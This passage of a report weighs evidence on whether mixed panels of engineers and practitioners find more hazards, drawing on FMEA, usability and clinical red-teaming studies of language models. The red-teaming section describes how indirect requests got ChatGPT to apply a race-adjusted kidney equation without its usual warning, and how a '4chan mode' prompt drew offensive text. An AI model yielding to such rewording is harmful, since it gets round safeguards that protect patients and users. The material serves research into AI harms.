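|---|---|---|---|
| No security knowledge, with catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Security knowledge, with catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.50 for threats and 0.40 for safeguards). But a comparison of six people with five can easily miss a real difference, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. It could not rule out a gap larger than their chosen margin of 0.7 points (*p* = 0.15 and 0.12). So the experiment showed neither that the groups differed nor that they were equally good.

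In 2023, members of the team republished the experiment with a fuller analysis. They listed as unsupported the claim that domain experts with a catalogue match security experts without one, and said they would need a larger sample to test it. The 2023 article has the same quality scores for these groups as the dissertation, so it adds no new participants, though it is sometimes taken for a follow-up.

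In the 2015 paper, domain experts with catalogues scored slightly lower on average than security experts. Gadyatskaya, Labunets and Paci, in *Towards Empirical Evaluation of Automated Risk Assessment Methods*, nevertheless cited it as showing that the domain experts did better.

The clearest finding is that, among people with security knowledge, those with a catalogue scored 1.32 points higher on threats than those without (*p* = 0.02), a very large effect of about 2.5 standard deviations. This supports the view that procedure matters. But among people with a catalogue, those with security knowledge scored 1.62 points higher than those without, so membership seems to have mattered at least as much. With four to six people in each group, neither figure is precise. The experiment also had no group that lacked both security knowledge and a catalogue, so it can't show how much a catalogue helps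 people without security knowledge, whom it was supposed to help most.

Only three of the 15 participants had any experience of risk assessment, and none had more than two years, so the "security experts" were not seasoned assessors. All the participants worked in air traffic management, but the dissertation doesn't identify any as controllers, so they may not have been frontline practitioners. The raters also judged overall quality rather than coverage.

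One rater's comment suggests that people don't automatically use what they know about their own field. The rater called one participant's list excellent because it was the only one to include a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. The other 14 participants worked in the same industry and presumably knew that aircraft must stay apart. A procedure that asked directly how an attack could affect aircraft in flight might have led them to list the threat too.

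A second experiment, described in *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2015), compared the two catalogues using 18 master's students who worked in pairs and knew almost nothing about air traffic management. According to Labunets, the five pairs with the specialised catalogue scored 3.33 on threats and 3.27 on safeguards, while the four with the general one scored 3.08 and 3.58. The differences were not significant, although the students found the specialised catalogue more useful. Their scores look better than those of many professionals, but the raters expected more from the professionals.

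The professionals' comments suggest consulting a catalogue after the first round of ideas. One had watched colleagues get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items. Another recommended starting from one's own experience and then using the catalogue to catch anything forgotten. In that order, a panel can use the catalogue as a checklist without anchoring its first ideas to it.

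### What a procedure can't supply

The number of real hazards on a panel's list depends on how many its members know about or can work out together, and on how many of those the procedure captures. Suppose the discharge assistant has 40 real hazards, of which the engineers know about 25 and a mixed panel knows about 35. Suppose also that open discussion captures 40% of what a panel knows and private lists capture 80%, in line with the twofold difference at Yale.

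| Panel | Open discussion | Private lists first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | 10 hazards (25% coverage) | 20 hazards (50%) |
| Mixed panel | 14 hazards (35%) | 28 hazards (70%) |

In this example, engineers with a good procedure find more hazards than a mixed panel with a poor one. But the engineers can't find more than 25 hazards under any procedure, and the mixed panel gains just as much from writing private lists first. The ranking also depends on the assumed numbers. If the engineers knew about only 15 hazards, they would find 12 using private lists, and the mixed panel would find more than that even in open discussion.

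When a better procedure doubles the output, membership matters more only if mixing more than doubles the number of hazards the panel knows about. The brainstorming studies can't show whether it does, because they didn't compare people from different occupations. The example also assumes that open discussion captures everyone's knowledge equally well. If groups mostly talk about what everyone already knows, they would tend to leave out the hazards only the nurse knows about, and the example would overstate how many hazards the mixed panel identifies in its meeting.

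A catalogue can raise the limit by giving a panel knowledge that none of its members has. Engineers who read the 2017 discharge log would learn about the dose-and-product mix-up, which they might never have thought to ask about. But the log has that entry because the project consulted people who knew how prescribing works. It has nothing like the invented splint in the emergency department audit, because no language model was drafting discharge letters at the time. Someone has to notice a new hazard before anyone can add it to a catalogue, and in that audit the people who noticed were physicians.

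## Evidence from other fields on who finds which hazards

To learn whether a mixed panel finds more hazards, a researcher has to change who sits on the panel and keep the procedure the same. Few experiments have done this. The closest come from software engineering, hospital pharmacy and usability testing, and none involved an AI system.

### Teams that did and didn't know the subject

People who know a field well may stop noticing what they take for granted. At a 1969 NATO conference on software, a speaker named Burkinshaw recommended having an "intelligent ignoramus" read the documentation, because such a person would notice missing information. In *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, Niknafs and Berry ran two experiments on a version of this idea, testing whether a team has more ideas for new software when only some of its members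 know the field than when all of them do.

The researchers needed a subject that some students knew well and others didn't know at all. A pilot study on university admissions failed because every student knew something about the topic. The researchers then chose a word processor for documents that mix a right-to-left language, such as Persian or Hebrew, with a left-to-right one. Few computer scientists in North America knew anything about such software unless they spoke a right-to-left language.

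The two experiments together had 40 teams of three, with ten teams for each possible mix. Every team heard a half-hour lecture on the subject, then spent half an hour typing in ideas for features. Niknafs and Berry, who both knew the subject well, rated the ideas themselves. They counted an idea as relevant if it related to the subject, and as feasible if it was also correct, clear and possible to build. A feasible idea was innovative if the rater knew of no existing program that had it. They sorted all the ideas alphabetically so that they couldn't tell which team had written them, and a third person helped to judge innovation.

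The table shows the median number of ideas per team, with the mean in brackets. The medians are a better guide because a few teams produced far more ideas than the rest.

| Members who didn't know the subject | All ideas | Relevant | Feasible | Innovative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (23.5) | 7.25 (10.3) | 1.75 (5.1) | 0.33 (1.6) |
| One | 16 (16.5) | 8.25 (8.4) | 3.5 (4.6) | 0.5 (1.1) |
| Two | 17 (18.3) | 6.75 (8.6) | 3.5 (4.2) | 0.33 (0.6) |
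| All three | 31.5 (31.9) | 7.5 (8.2) | 4.5 (6.4) | 0.67 (1.6) |

The two middle rows show the mixed teams, which should stand out if mixing helped but mostly don't. Teams with one member who didn't know the subject had the highest median for relevant ideas, but teams in which nobody knew it had the highest medians on the other three measures. None of the differences between mixes was statistically significant (*p* ranged from 0.18 to 0.94), although ten teams per mix could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect when teams vary so much.

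Training in computing made a clearer difference. Teams with more computer science and software engineering students produced significantly more ideas, and more feasible and innovative ones. Everyone on the teams that didn't know the subject was a computer science student, compared with an average of one in three on the teams that knew it best. The good results in the bottom row may therefore be due to training in computing rather than to not knowing the subject.

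The first experiment, which used only computing students, gave some support to mixed teams, but it had few teams, and most of them had no member who knew the subject. To balance the numbers, Niknafs and Berry had to recruit students from other technical fields for the second experiment. The apparent benefit of mixing disappeared when they combined the data from both experiments. They suggest that the first result may have been a fluke, that the combined analysis may have missed a real effect, or that the change in students' backgrounds may have altered the outcome. They call their results "not conclusive" but still conclude that a team benefits from a computing specialist who doesn't know the subject. Their statistics on the mix of members are too weak to support this conclusion.

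The experiments also differed from a hazard panel in that the participants were students and proposed features rather than hazards. Two of the raters had designed the study and had a hypothesis to test. Even the students who knew the subject had technical training, so they resembled a doctor who designs clinical software more than a nurse who doesn't. Niknafs and Berry counted how many ideas each team had, not how many were missing from other teams' lists, so they couldn't detect the value of a member who adds only a few ideas that nobody else has.

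### Two hospital teams and the same drugs

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) studied work much closer to that of a hazard panel. In an FMEA, a team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores every failure. Shebl recruited two teams from two large London teaching hospitals in the same trust. Both analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high.

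| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Two microbiology consultants | One respiratory consultant |
| Pharmacists | Two | Four, including the lead for infectious disease |
| Nurses | One clinical practice educator | One orthopaedic nurse, one infection control nurse |
| Others | A clinical risk manager and a laboratory manager | None |

Each team met four times for 90 minutes. Shebl and a colleague gave both teams the same instructions and the same start and end points for the process, and did not contribute to the discussions. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, for a total of 83 different failures. The shared failures included wrong doses, wrongly labelled blood samples and patients who had no cannula for the drug.

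Some of the differences between the teams' process maps seem to reflect their members' occupations. Team 1, which included the laboratory manager, treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. Team 2, which had four pharmacists, included a pharmacy review twice. Shebl suggests that membership may have influenced the lists, but the teams also differed in their personalities, experience and conversations, and comparing two teams can't separate these causes.

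The count of 17 shared failures depends partly on judgment, because the teams wrote their lists at different levels of detail. For example, Shebl matched Team 1's entry about not finding a doctor to write the prescription with three entries from Team 2 about doctors failing to write one. Stricter matching would have given a lower count.

The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered most. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three to get an overall score. Team 2's overall scores for the 17 shared failures added up to nearly four times Team 1's. The two teams' top five failures had none in common, so a hospital fixing only the top five would have fixed different problems depending on the team.

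### Checking the lists against real incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

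Neither team listed omitted doses as a failure, although patients miss doses on ordinary wards and each team had at least one nurse and two pharmacists. Having someone on the panel who works close to a hazard evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will mention it. Similarly, most of the air traffic professionals in the threat catalogue experiment did not list the loss of separation between aircraft.

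The 59% doesn't measure coverage, because seven reports of an omitted dose all describe the same type of hazard. Staff also report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl's thesis cites a comparison in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patients' records found. Incident reports can therefore prove that a team missed something, but not that its list is complete.

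The researchers also asked 56 staff who had not joined either team to comment on the results. Only three replied, all consultants. One had seen Team 1's analysis and noticed that it left out checks for penicillin allergy. In this consultant's experience, the most common failing was that staff didn't record when they gave a dose and when they took the blood sample, so doctors couldn't interpret the drug level. Team 1 had left this problem out, but Team 2 had included part of it among its top five failures, warning that results would be unreliable if nobody wrote the time of the sample on the request form.

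### Estimating how many failures both teams missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on two lists of hazards. Team 1 found 17 of the 50 failures on Team 2's list, or 34%. If Team 2's list is a fair sample of all the failures, Team 1 found about 34% of the total. Team 1 found 50 failures, so the total would be about 147.

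In general, if two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Between them, the two teams found 83 failures, about 56% of the estimated 147, which leaves about 64 that neither team listed. The estimate is rough. Even if the method's assumptions held exactly, the 95% range for the total would be about 100 to 185 because of chance alone. The total also depends heavily on how many failures are judged to be shared. It would be 179 with 14 shared failures and 125 with 20.

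The main assumption is that the two lists are independent, so hazards on one list are as likely as the rest to be on the other. This can fail in two ways, as the invented examples below show. In both examples, the true number of hazards is 100.

| | Some hazards are obvious to everyone | Two groups look in different places |
|---|---|---|
| What each team finds | All 20 obvious hazards and a quarter of the 80 others | 60% of the 50 hazards in its own field and 10% of the 50 in the other team's field |
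| Length of each list | 40 | 35 |
| Hazards on both lists | 25 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 64 | 204 |
| Hazards found by the two teams together | 55 | 64 |
| Estimated coverage | 86% | 31% |
| True coverage | 55% | 64% |

In the first example, the teams appear to have found nearly everything because they have mainly found the same obvious hazards. In the other example, the teams share few hazards because an engineer and a nurse look in different places, but the small overlap still raises the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain.

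The London estimate could be too low or too high. Both teams named the obvious dangers of wrong doses and wrong patients, and both overlooked omitted doses, which makes the estimate too low. Differences in specialism, entries that Shebl failed to match and failures that could never happen would all make it too high. The 56% is a share of failure types, while the 59% of incidents that the teams anticipated is a share of individual reports, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

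A hospital that compares hazard lists from engineers and nurses should therefore be careful with this method. A small overlap may only mean that the groups know about different things. Even if the lists overlap a lot, both groups may have missed the same difficult hazards.

### Other comparisons of who finds what

Usability research compares practitioners and specialists more directly. In a usability inspection, people work through a program looking for features that will cause trouble for its users. *Usability Inspection* (Følstad, Anda and Sjøberg, 2008) compared 15 people who worked in the field a program was meant for with 12 usability experts. It checked both groups' findings against the problems that appeared when users tried the software, as a substitute for a complete list of problems.

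The practitioners' findings were as valid as the usability experts', but less thorough. On average, two practitioners produced results of similar quality to one expert's. Unlike the security novices, the practitioners were no more prone to false alarms than the experts, probably because they were judging software for their own kind of work.

Practitioners may also find more important problems. In *Work-domain experts as evaluators*, groups of practitioners and groups of usability experts inspected three applications. The practitioners listed fewer problems and suggestions, but theirs were more severe on average, and the developers gave them higher priority. A hospital that only counted the items on each list would have undervalued the practitioners' contribution. However, these studies concern usability problems, and a user test of about an hour is unlikely to reveal a rare failure that harms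 one patient in ten thousand.

An earlier experiment by Carver and colleagues, which Niknafs and Berry summarise, supports the same conclusion. People with computing degrees detected fewer defects in an inspection than people who had studied other subjects. In Niknafs and Berry's own experiments, however, computing students were better at inventing features. Finding faults in a design may require different knowledge from creating one, and a risk panel's work is more like an inspection.

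Some variety doesn't require different occupations. In another usability experiment, three inspectors who each examined a program from one assigned perspective together found about 30% more problems than three who used the usual general method. A panel of engineers could copy this by asking one member to think only about the night shift and another only about the GP who receives the letter, but they would still be limited by what they know about either.

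Two teams also differed widely in a second hospital study. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* describes how they analysed the dispensing of medicines by pharmacists at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka. Team A listed 48 failures and Team B 42, but they concentrated on different steps. Team A found 14 failures in handing over medicines with spoken instructions, and Team B found six. For selecting pre-packed medicines and writing instructions on them, Team A found five and Team B 12. At any one step, the teams can't share more failures than the shorter list contains. Across all steps, they therefore shared at most 33, which means they found at least 57 different failures between them.

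### Different occupations or just a second team?

In Shebl's study, Team 2 added 33 hazards to Team 1's list of 50, an increase of 66%, even though both teams had doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Much of the increase probably came from having seven more people spend six hours on the problem. So if a group of nurses and GPs added 33 hazards to a list of 50 by a hospital's engineers, that wouldn't by itself show that their knowledge of the wards made the difference, because another group of engineers might have added a similar number.

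The way the teams worked may also explain part of the increase. Shebl's teams worked by discussion and consensus rather than starting with private lists, so Team 2 may have added failures that people on Team 1 knew about but never mentioned. Having Team 1's members write private lists first might have revealed some of these failures with much less work than adding a second team.

To isolate the effect of occupation, a hospital would need to compare a second panel of engineers with a second panel of practitioners, giving both the same number of people, procedure and time. If the engineers added 25 hazards to the first panel's list and the practitioners added 33, only the difference of eight would be due to occupation. None of the studies described here made this comparison with hazards. Niknafs and Berry came closest to varying the mix under controlled conditions, and they found no reliable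 effect.

Occupation may still make a difference. Shebl compared two teams that both knew the wards well, so the study can't show what a team without any practitioners would have missed. Many of the failures the teams listed came from the daily work of a hospital, such as a doctor writing a new prescription without telling the nurse. People who had only read the prescribing guidelines might not have thought of that. A software engineer and a GP also share much less knowledge than two hospital teams do, so occupation could matter more on an AI panel than it did in Shebl's study.

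Adding a second team therefore has a large and fairly well-supported benefit, but no one has measured how much more it helps if that team comes from a different occupation. The usability studies suggest that this extra benefit may come more from the seriousness of the problems practitioners find than from their number.

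## Evidence from AI on who finds which harms

In several recent exercises, clinicians and computer scientists worked together to look for harmful answers from language models. These exercises are much closer to a hospital's decision about its discharge assistant than studies of antibiotics or word processors are. But the organisers mainly wanted to find faults in the models, so they didn't compare the people looking for them.

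### Two clinical red-team exercises

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held before a machine learning conference in August 2024. Of the 46 participants, 18 said they had a clinical background. The organisers formed 12 groups of three to five people, put at least one clinician in each and gave them about two hours. A clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group thought of ways a language model could help with it. The groups then typed realistic requests into up to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They acted as clinicians trying to help a patient, not as attackers.

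The groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers, about one for every three person-hours. One group gave GPT-4o the role of a joint replacement surgeon, described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain, pain shooting down the back of her leg and redness in front of her kneecap, and asked for her surgical options. GPT-4o discussed several and described a total knee replacement as likely to be the most effective. The group objected that she probably had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa at the front of the knee, none of which would be a good reason to replace the joint. The answer looked thorough and recommended checking her hip and spine, so someone without medical training could easily have accepted it.

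Another prompt concerned a two-year-old with a low bicarbonate level who had wet only two nappies in 48 hours. GPT-4o listed five tests, gave a reason for each, and recommended fluids and an urgent referral to a specialist. It didn't tell the doctor to give glucose immediately, an omission that the group said could be fatal. An engineer could have checked every statement in the answer and still missed the omission.

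Other failures took no medical knowledge to notice. One group uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelling one copy "before" surgery and the other "after", and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become. Mistral 7B recommended support organisations in Toronto that didn't exist, which anyone could have discovered by looking them up.

Two to four months later, the organisers retried the prompts on five models. The same kind of fault recurred in 27 of 37 attempts (73%) on the model where a group had first reported it, and in 62 of 103 attempts (60%) on other models. GPT-4o did best, repeating only four of 14 faults that groups had found in other models. The knee prompt caused the same fault in all five. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer doesn't prove that a fault is gone.

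*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger exercise at Stanford University with 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Each table had at least one clinical expert and one computer scientist. Participants wrote 376 prompts, and the researchers collected answers from four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers with medical training judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20%) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. At least one answer was inappropriate for 178 of the prompts (47%).

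The Stanford counts are more informative than the workshop's because three reviewers independently assessed every prompt. At the workshop, Balazadeh and colleagues asked groups to report only failures, so the number of prompts they tried is unknown, and the groups' own clinicians decided what was harmful.

### Provoking a harmful answer and recognising it

Finding a harm in a red-team exercise requires provoking a bad answer and noticing that it is bad. The organisers at Stanford saw participants with medical backgrounds help with the first task by introducing realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants helped by describing ways to word a prompt to test a model's limits.

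One of the failures shows how clinical and technical knowledge could combine. For years, doctors used an equation that adjusted estimates of kidney function for Black patients, a practice now discouraged in medicine. ChatGPT usually added a warning when participants asked directly whether such an adjustment was necessary, but when they asked it to calculate a patient's kidney function with the old equation, it usually did so without one. A person needs clinical knowledge to know that the equation is a problem, and some experience of language models to guess that an indirect request may avoid the warning. But Chang and colleagues don't say who wrote these prompts, and they didn't count the two groups' contributions separately.

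Recognising the harm can also require specialist knowledge. One set of invented notes recorded that a patient was on "SCDs", devices that squeeze the legs to prevent blood clots. ChatGPT wrote that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots, an error that only someone who knew the abbreviation would notice. In another case, the notes listed a caesarean section but ChatGPT wrote that the patient had never been pregnant, an error most engineers would have caught.

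Anthropic had the same difficulty when it paid members of the public to attack its models. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some crowdworkers elicited answers that took specialist knowledge to judge, and the researchers weren't sure the crowdworkers had it. But Anthropic's own staff also found successful attacks that weren't in the crowdworkers' data. For example, asking a model to enter "4chan mode", named after a website known for abuse, made it produce offensive text. This suggests technical experts can find failures that outsiders miss, although it wasn't a controlled comparison either.

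None of these studies compared its mixed groups with a technical-only group of the same size working for the same time. Every table in both clinical exercises was mixed, so the exercises show that groups with clinicians find harmful answers, but not how many of those answers a group of engineers would have missed. Balazadeh and colleagues write that clinicians help to identify faults that developers "may not" recognise. The knee and glucose examples make this plausible, but the workshop didn't test it. The workshop also had no clinician-only group, so it can't show what the engineers added.

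Researchers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. The Stanford team published its prompts and answers with the reviewers' comments, so engineers could judge the same answers without seeing those comments. If they flagged, for example, 200 of the 303 inappropriate answers, they would have missed about a third. This would measure only how well engineers recognise harm. To test how well they can prompt a model into harmful answers, technical-only groups would need to write their own prompts and clinicians would need to judge the results. Both tests should also count false alarms.

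### Whether newer models change the picture

Much better models have replaced those in the two exercises, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how a tool that a hospital would buy today would perform. The evidence about people stays relevant longer, because a reader still needs to know what SCDs are to notice that a summary has left them out. Newer models can also introduce faults. At Stanford, 81 prompts (21.5%) got appropriate answers from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from a later version.

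Researchers have found errors similar to the knee example in more recent models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on diagnosis. Useful context from an expert improved all of them, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input from a clinician made 14 of them significantly worse, and the average loss was 5.4 points. This matters when choosing a panel because clinicians who know which mistaken assumptions their colleagues make can test for them.

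Recent clinical tests generally don't compare clinicians with engineers. Physicians developed 60 cases for Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, such as a patient who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health handled clear emergencies well but recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in more than half of the cases physicians considered emergencies. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated more of the testing in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They had software generate the attacks and judge most of the answers, and they checked its judgments against those of clinicians.

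The health technology company Cortico tested some of the latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on its own set of cases. The six best missed only 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases, but they treated 27% to 29% of minor ones as more urgent than they were. A two-hour workshop will find it harder to detect faults as rare as the missed serious cases. If a model misses 2% of serious cases, a group that tries 20 of them has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one miss. Clinicians may therefore be more useful for choosing difficult cases and setting the standard for a good answer than for typing prompts themselves.

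### Matching raters to the people affected

The best measurement of how the choice of rater affects judgments of harm concerns demographic groups. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 227 people tried to make a Google language model break its safety rules, producing 8,360 conversations. Some attacks aimed to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. The researchers compared raters who belonged to the targeted group with raters who didn't.

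Raters from the target group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of these conversations. For the other raters, Weidinger and colleagues give 30% in their text and 39% in their table of results. Neither combined figure fits their separate results, in which the other raters flagged 41% of conversations under each rule:

| Rule | Raters from the target group | Other raters | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
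| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Matching therefore made a moderate difference to ratings of hate speech and no clear difference to ratings of stereotypes. The raters also seemed to notice different things. People from the target group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while others more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A higher rate doesn't prove that the matched raters were more accurate, because there was no independent record of which conversations were harmful. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people affected should have priority in judging offence against them, which is partly an argument about legitimacy.

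They also tested whether attackers did better when they belonged to the group they were attacking, and found no significant difference. Belonging to the targeted group seems to have affected how people recognised harm more than how well they provoked it. If the same were true of occupations, a hospital would gain more from asking nurses to judge a model's answers than from asking them to write the attacks. But nursing, unlike belonging to an ethnic group, teaches people which requests hospital staff really make, and this could help them provoke failures too.

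### The risks that developers write down

Researchers can compare groups by the risks they list, as well as by what they find when they test a model in red-team exercises. Developers describe a model and its limits in a document called a model card. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and searched them for sections about risks, limitations or misuse.

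Only 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing useful, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, often in wording copied from another card. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks and checked a sample of 50 cards, where its output matched human readers' judgments 90% of the time. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

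Rao and colleagues then sorted the developers' risks into seven categories and did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
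| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one, criminals used fake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Academic researchers gave more attention to malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in a separate repository, and much more to overreliance, which made up 7%.

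The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't measure how many risks developers are unaware of. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so developers who write a lot about bias will appear to neglect everything else. The comparison also counts copied text every time it appears. The incident records are incomplete too, because journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a clerk's trust in a wrong summary. Most cards describe a general model before anyone has used it in a particular setting, when local hazards are hard to predict.

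Adding frontline practitioners would fill only some of these gaps. A bank's fraud investigator has special knowledge of investment scams that a nurse lacks. But practitioners in many workplaces could identify overreliance, since they can see when colleagues stop checking the AI's output.

### Lists from teachers, caseworkers and the public

In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) compared developers and practitioners more directly. They interviewed 23 educators, mostly teachers and support staff, and six people from companies and charities that make educational software. The software makers focused on harms they could measure from a model's output, such as toxic content, bias, privacy violations and false statements.

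The educators knew about these problems but felt most able to handle them in class. They worried more about effects that appear only over time or across a school. Students might learn less or miss out on social development, and teachers might have more work and less say over how they teach. A tester who reads a tutoring program's answers one at a time could find them all correct and still miss that students have stopped solving problems themselves.

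This is the closest evidence on whether practitioners and technical experts identify different harms, and the difference is what supporters of mixed panels would expect. But 23 people will usually name more harms than six, and the interviewers asked software makers about their own products and educators about tools they had used. The software makers may also have known about the wider harms but considered them the responsibility of schools. Harvey and colleagues warn against generalising from six software makers and report that those companies mostly couldn't measure or reduce the wider harms.

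Social service workers raised similar concerns in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025). Some feared that junior staff would rely too much on the tool and fail to recognise poor advice. Others noticed that it missed details of a case. It recommended cognitive behavioural therapy for one client who, in the worker's judgment, lacked the intellectual capacity to benefit from it. A software engineer reading the same recommendation would probably have had no reason to question it.

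Other studies suggest that people tend to notice the harms closest to their own role. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) asked people to write scenarios about generative AI in the news. News consumers wrote more about well-being, technology developers stood out for their concern with safety, and content producers often described threats to the quality of journalism. The scenarios still left out some impacts that experts had identified elsewhere.

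Members of the public also have their own pattern of concerns, though they may have no experience of the workplace where the AI is used. When participants in *Particip-AI* (2024) considered how people might misuse an AI system, 35.3% mentioned social or psychological effects and 32.5% mentioned economic ones. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw more benefit in AI than the public did. But its participants rated statements, so the study can't show which harms they would have thought of on their own.

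### Differences that come from the instructions

Some of the apparent differences between groups may come from how researchers asked the question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, gave some participants short stories about people using a healthcare tool. Those participants' answers were spread fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, while 79.1% of answers from participants who didn't read the stories concerned privacy or well-being. Reading about a workplace might therefore give engineers some of the breadth that practitioners get from experience, although someone has to know enough about the work to write a realistic story.

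Instructions also affect automated red-teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, only 38 of which relied on people. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions but not the attacking model. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than intermediate ones.

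The attackers were language models, so the experiment can't show whether nurses or engineers would respond the same way. But it does suggest a problem with comparisons in which the groups answered different questions, such as the one between educators and software makers.

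## Whether mixed panels estimate risk more accurately

Once a panel has listed the hazards, it has to judge how likely and how severe each one is. Members rarely agree, and the simplest way to reach a single figure is to average their estimates. Suppose four people estimate how many of the next 1,000 discharge letters will omit a recorded allergy, and the true number turns out to be 5. Two engineers say 8 and 10, and two nurses say 1 and 3. Each estimate is off by at least 2, but the average, 5.5, is off by only 0.5. If the nurses had been wrong by the same amounts in the other direction, saying 9 and 7, the average would have been 8.5.

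### When errors cancel out

Statisticians usually measure accuracy by squared error, the difference between an estimate and the truth multiplied by itself. Let θ be the true value, *sᵢ* the estimate of member *i* and *c* the panel's average. Each member's error has two parts, the distance from the member to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

*sᵢ* − θ = (*sᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − θ)

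Squaring both sides gives:

(*sᵢ* − θ)² = (*sᵢ* − *c*)² + 2(*sᵢ* − *c*)(*c* − θ) + (*c* − θ)²

The next step is to average this over all the members. The differences *sᵢ* − *c* add up to zero, because *c* is the average of the estimates, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives:

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*sᵢ* − θ)² − average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

In words, the panel's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Page, who wrote the "diversity trumps ability" paper with Hong, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It explains the difference between the two panels:

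| | Nurses say 1 and 3 | Nurses say 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All four estimates | 8, 10, 1, 3 | 8, 10, 7, 9 |
| Squared errors | 9, 25, 16, 4 | 9, 25, 4, 16 |
| Average squared error | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Variance of the estimates | 13.25 | 1.25 |
| Panel's squared error | 0.25 | 12.25 |

Individual members are equally accurate in both columns. Averaging removes almost all the error when the engineers guess too high and the nurses too low, but very little when both groups guess too high.

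The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it can't be evidence that mixed panels do better. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that a panel's squared error is never greater than its members' average squared error. A new member can raise both the variance and the average squared error. If a fifth person joined the more accurate panel and guessed 25, the variance would rise from 13.25 to 71.44 and the panel's squared error from 0.25 to 19.36.

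Page also gives a version for the error that a panel of *n* people can expect over many questions:

expected squared error = *B*² + (1/*n*) × *Var* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *Cov*

Here *B* is the members' average bias, *Var* is the average variance of their estimates, and *Cov* measures how much their errors rise and fall together. Suppose *B* is 3, *Var* is 4 and *Cov* is 1. A panel of four then has an expected squared error of 10.75, and adding 96 people with the same bias only lowers it to 10.03. But if two of the original four had a bias of +3 and the other two had a bias of −3, *B* would be zero and the expected squared error would fall to 1.75.

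*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes that the best person to add to a group is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, although any remaining bias still limits the group's accuracy. A hospital would find this advice hard to follow, because it would need records of both groups' past estimates and the outcomes to know that its nurses underestimate a risk that its engineers overestimate.

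### Experts and superforecasters

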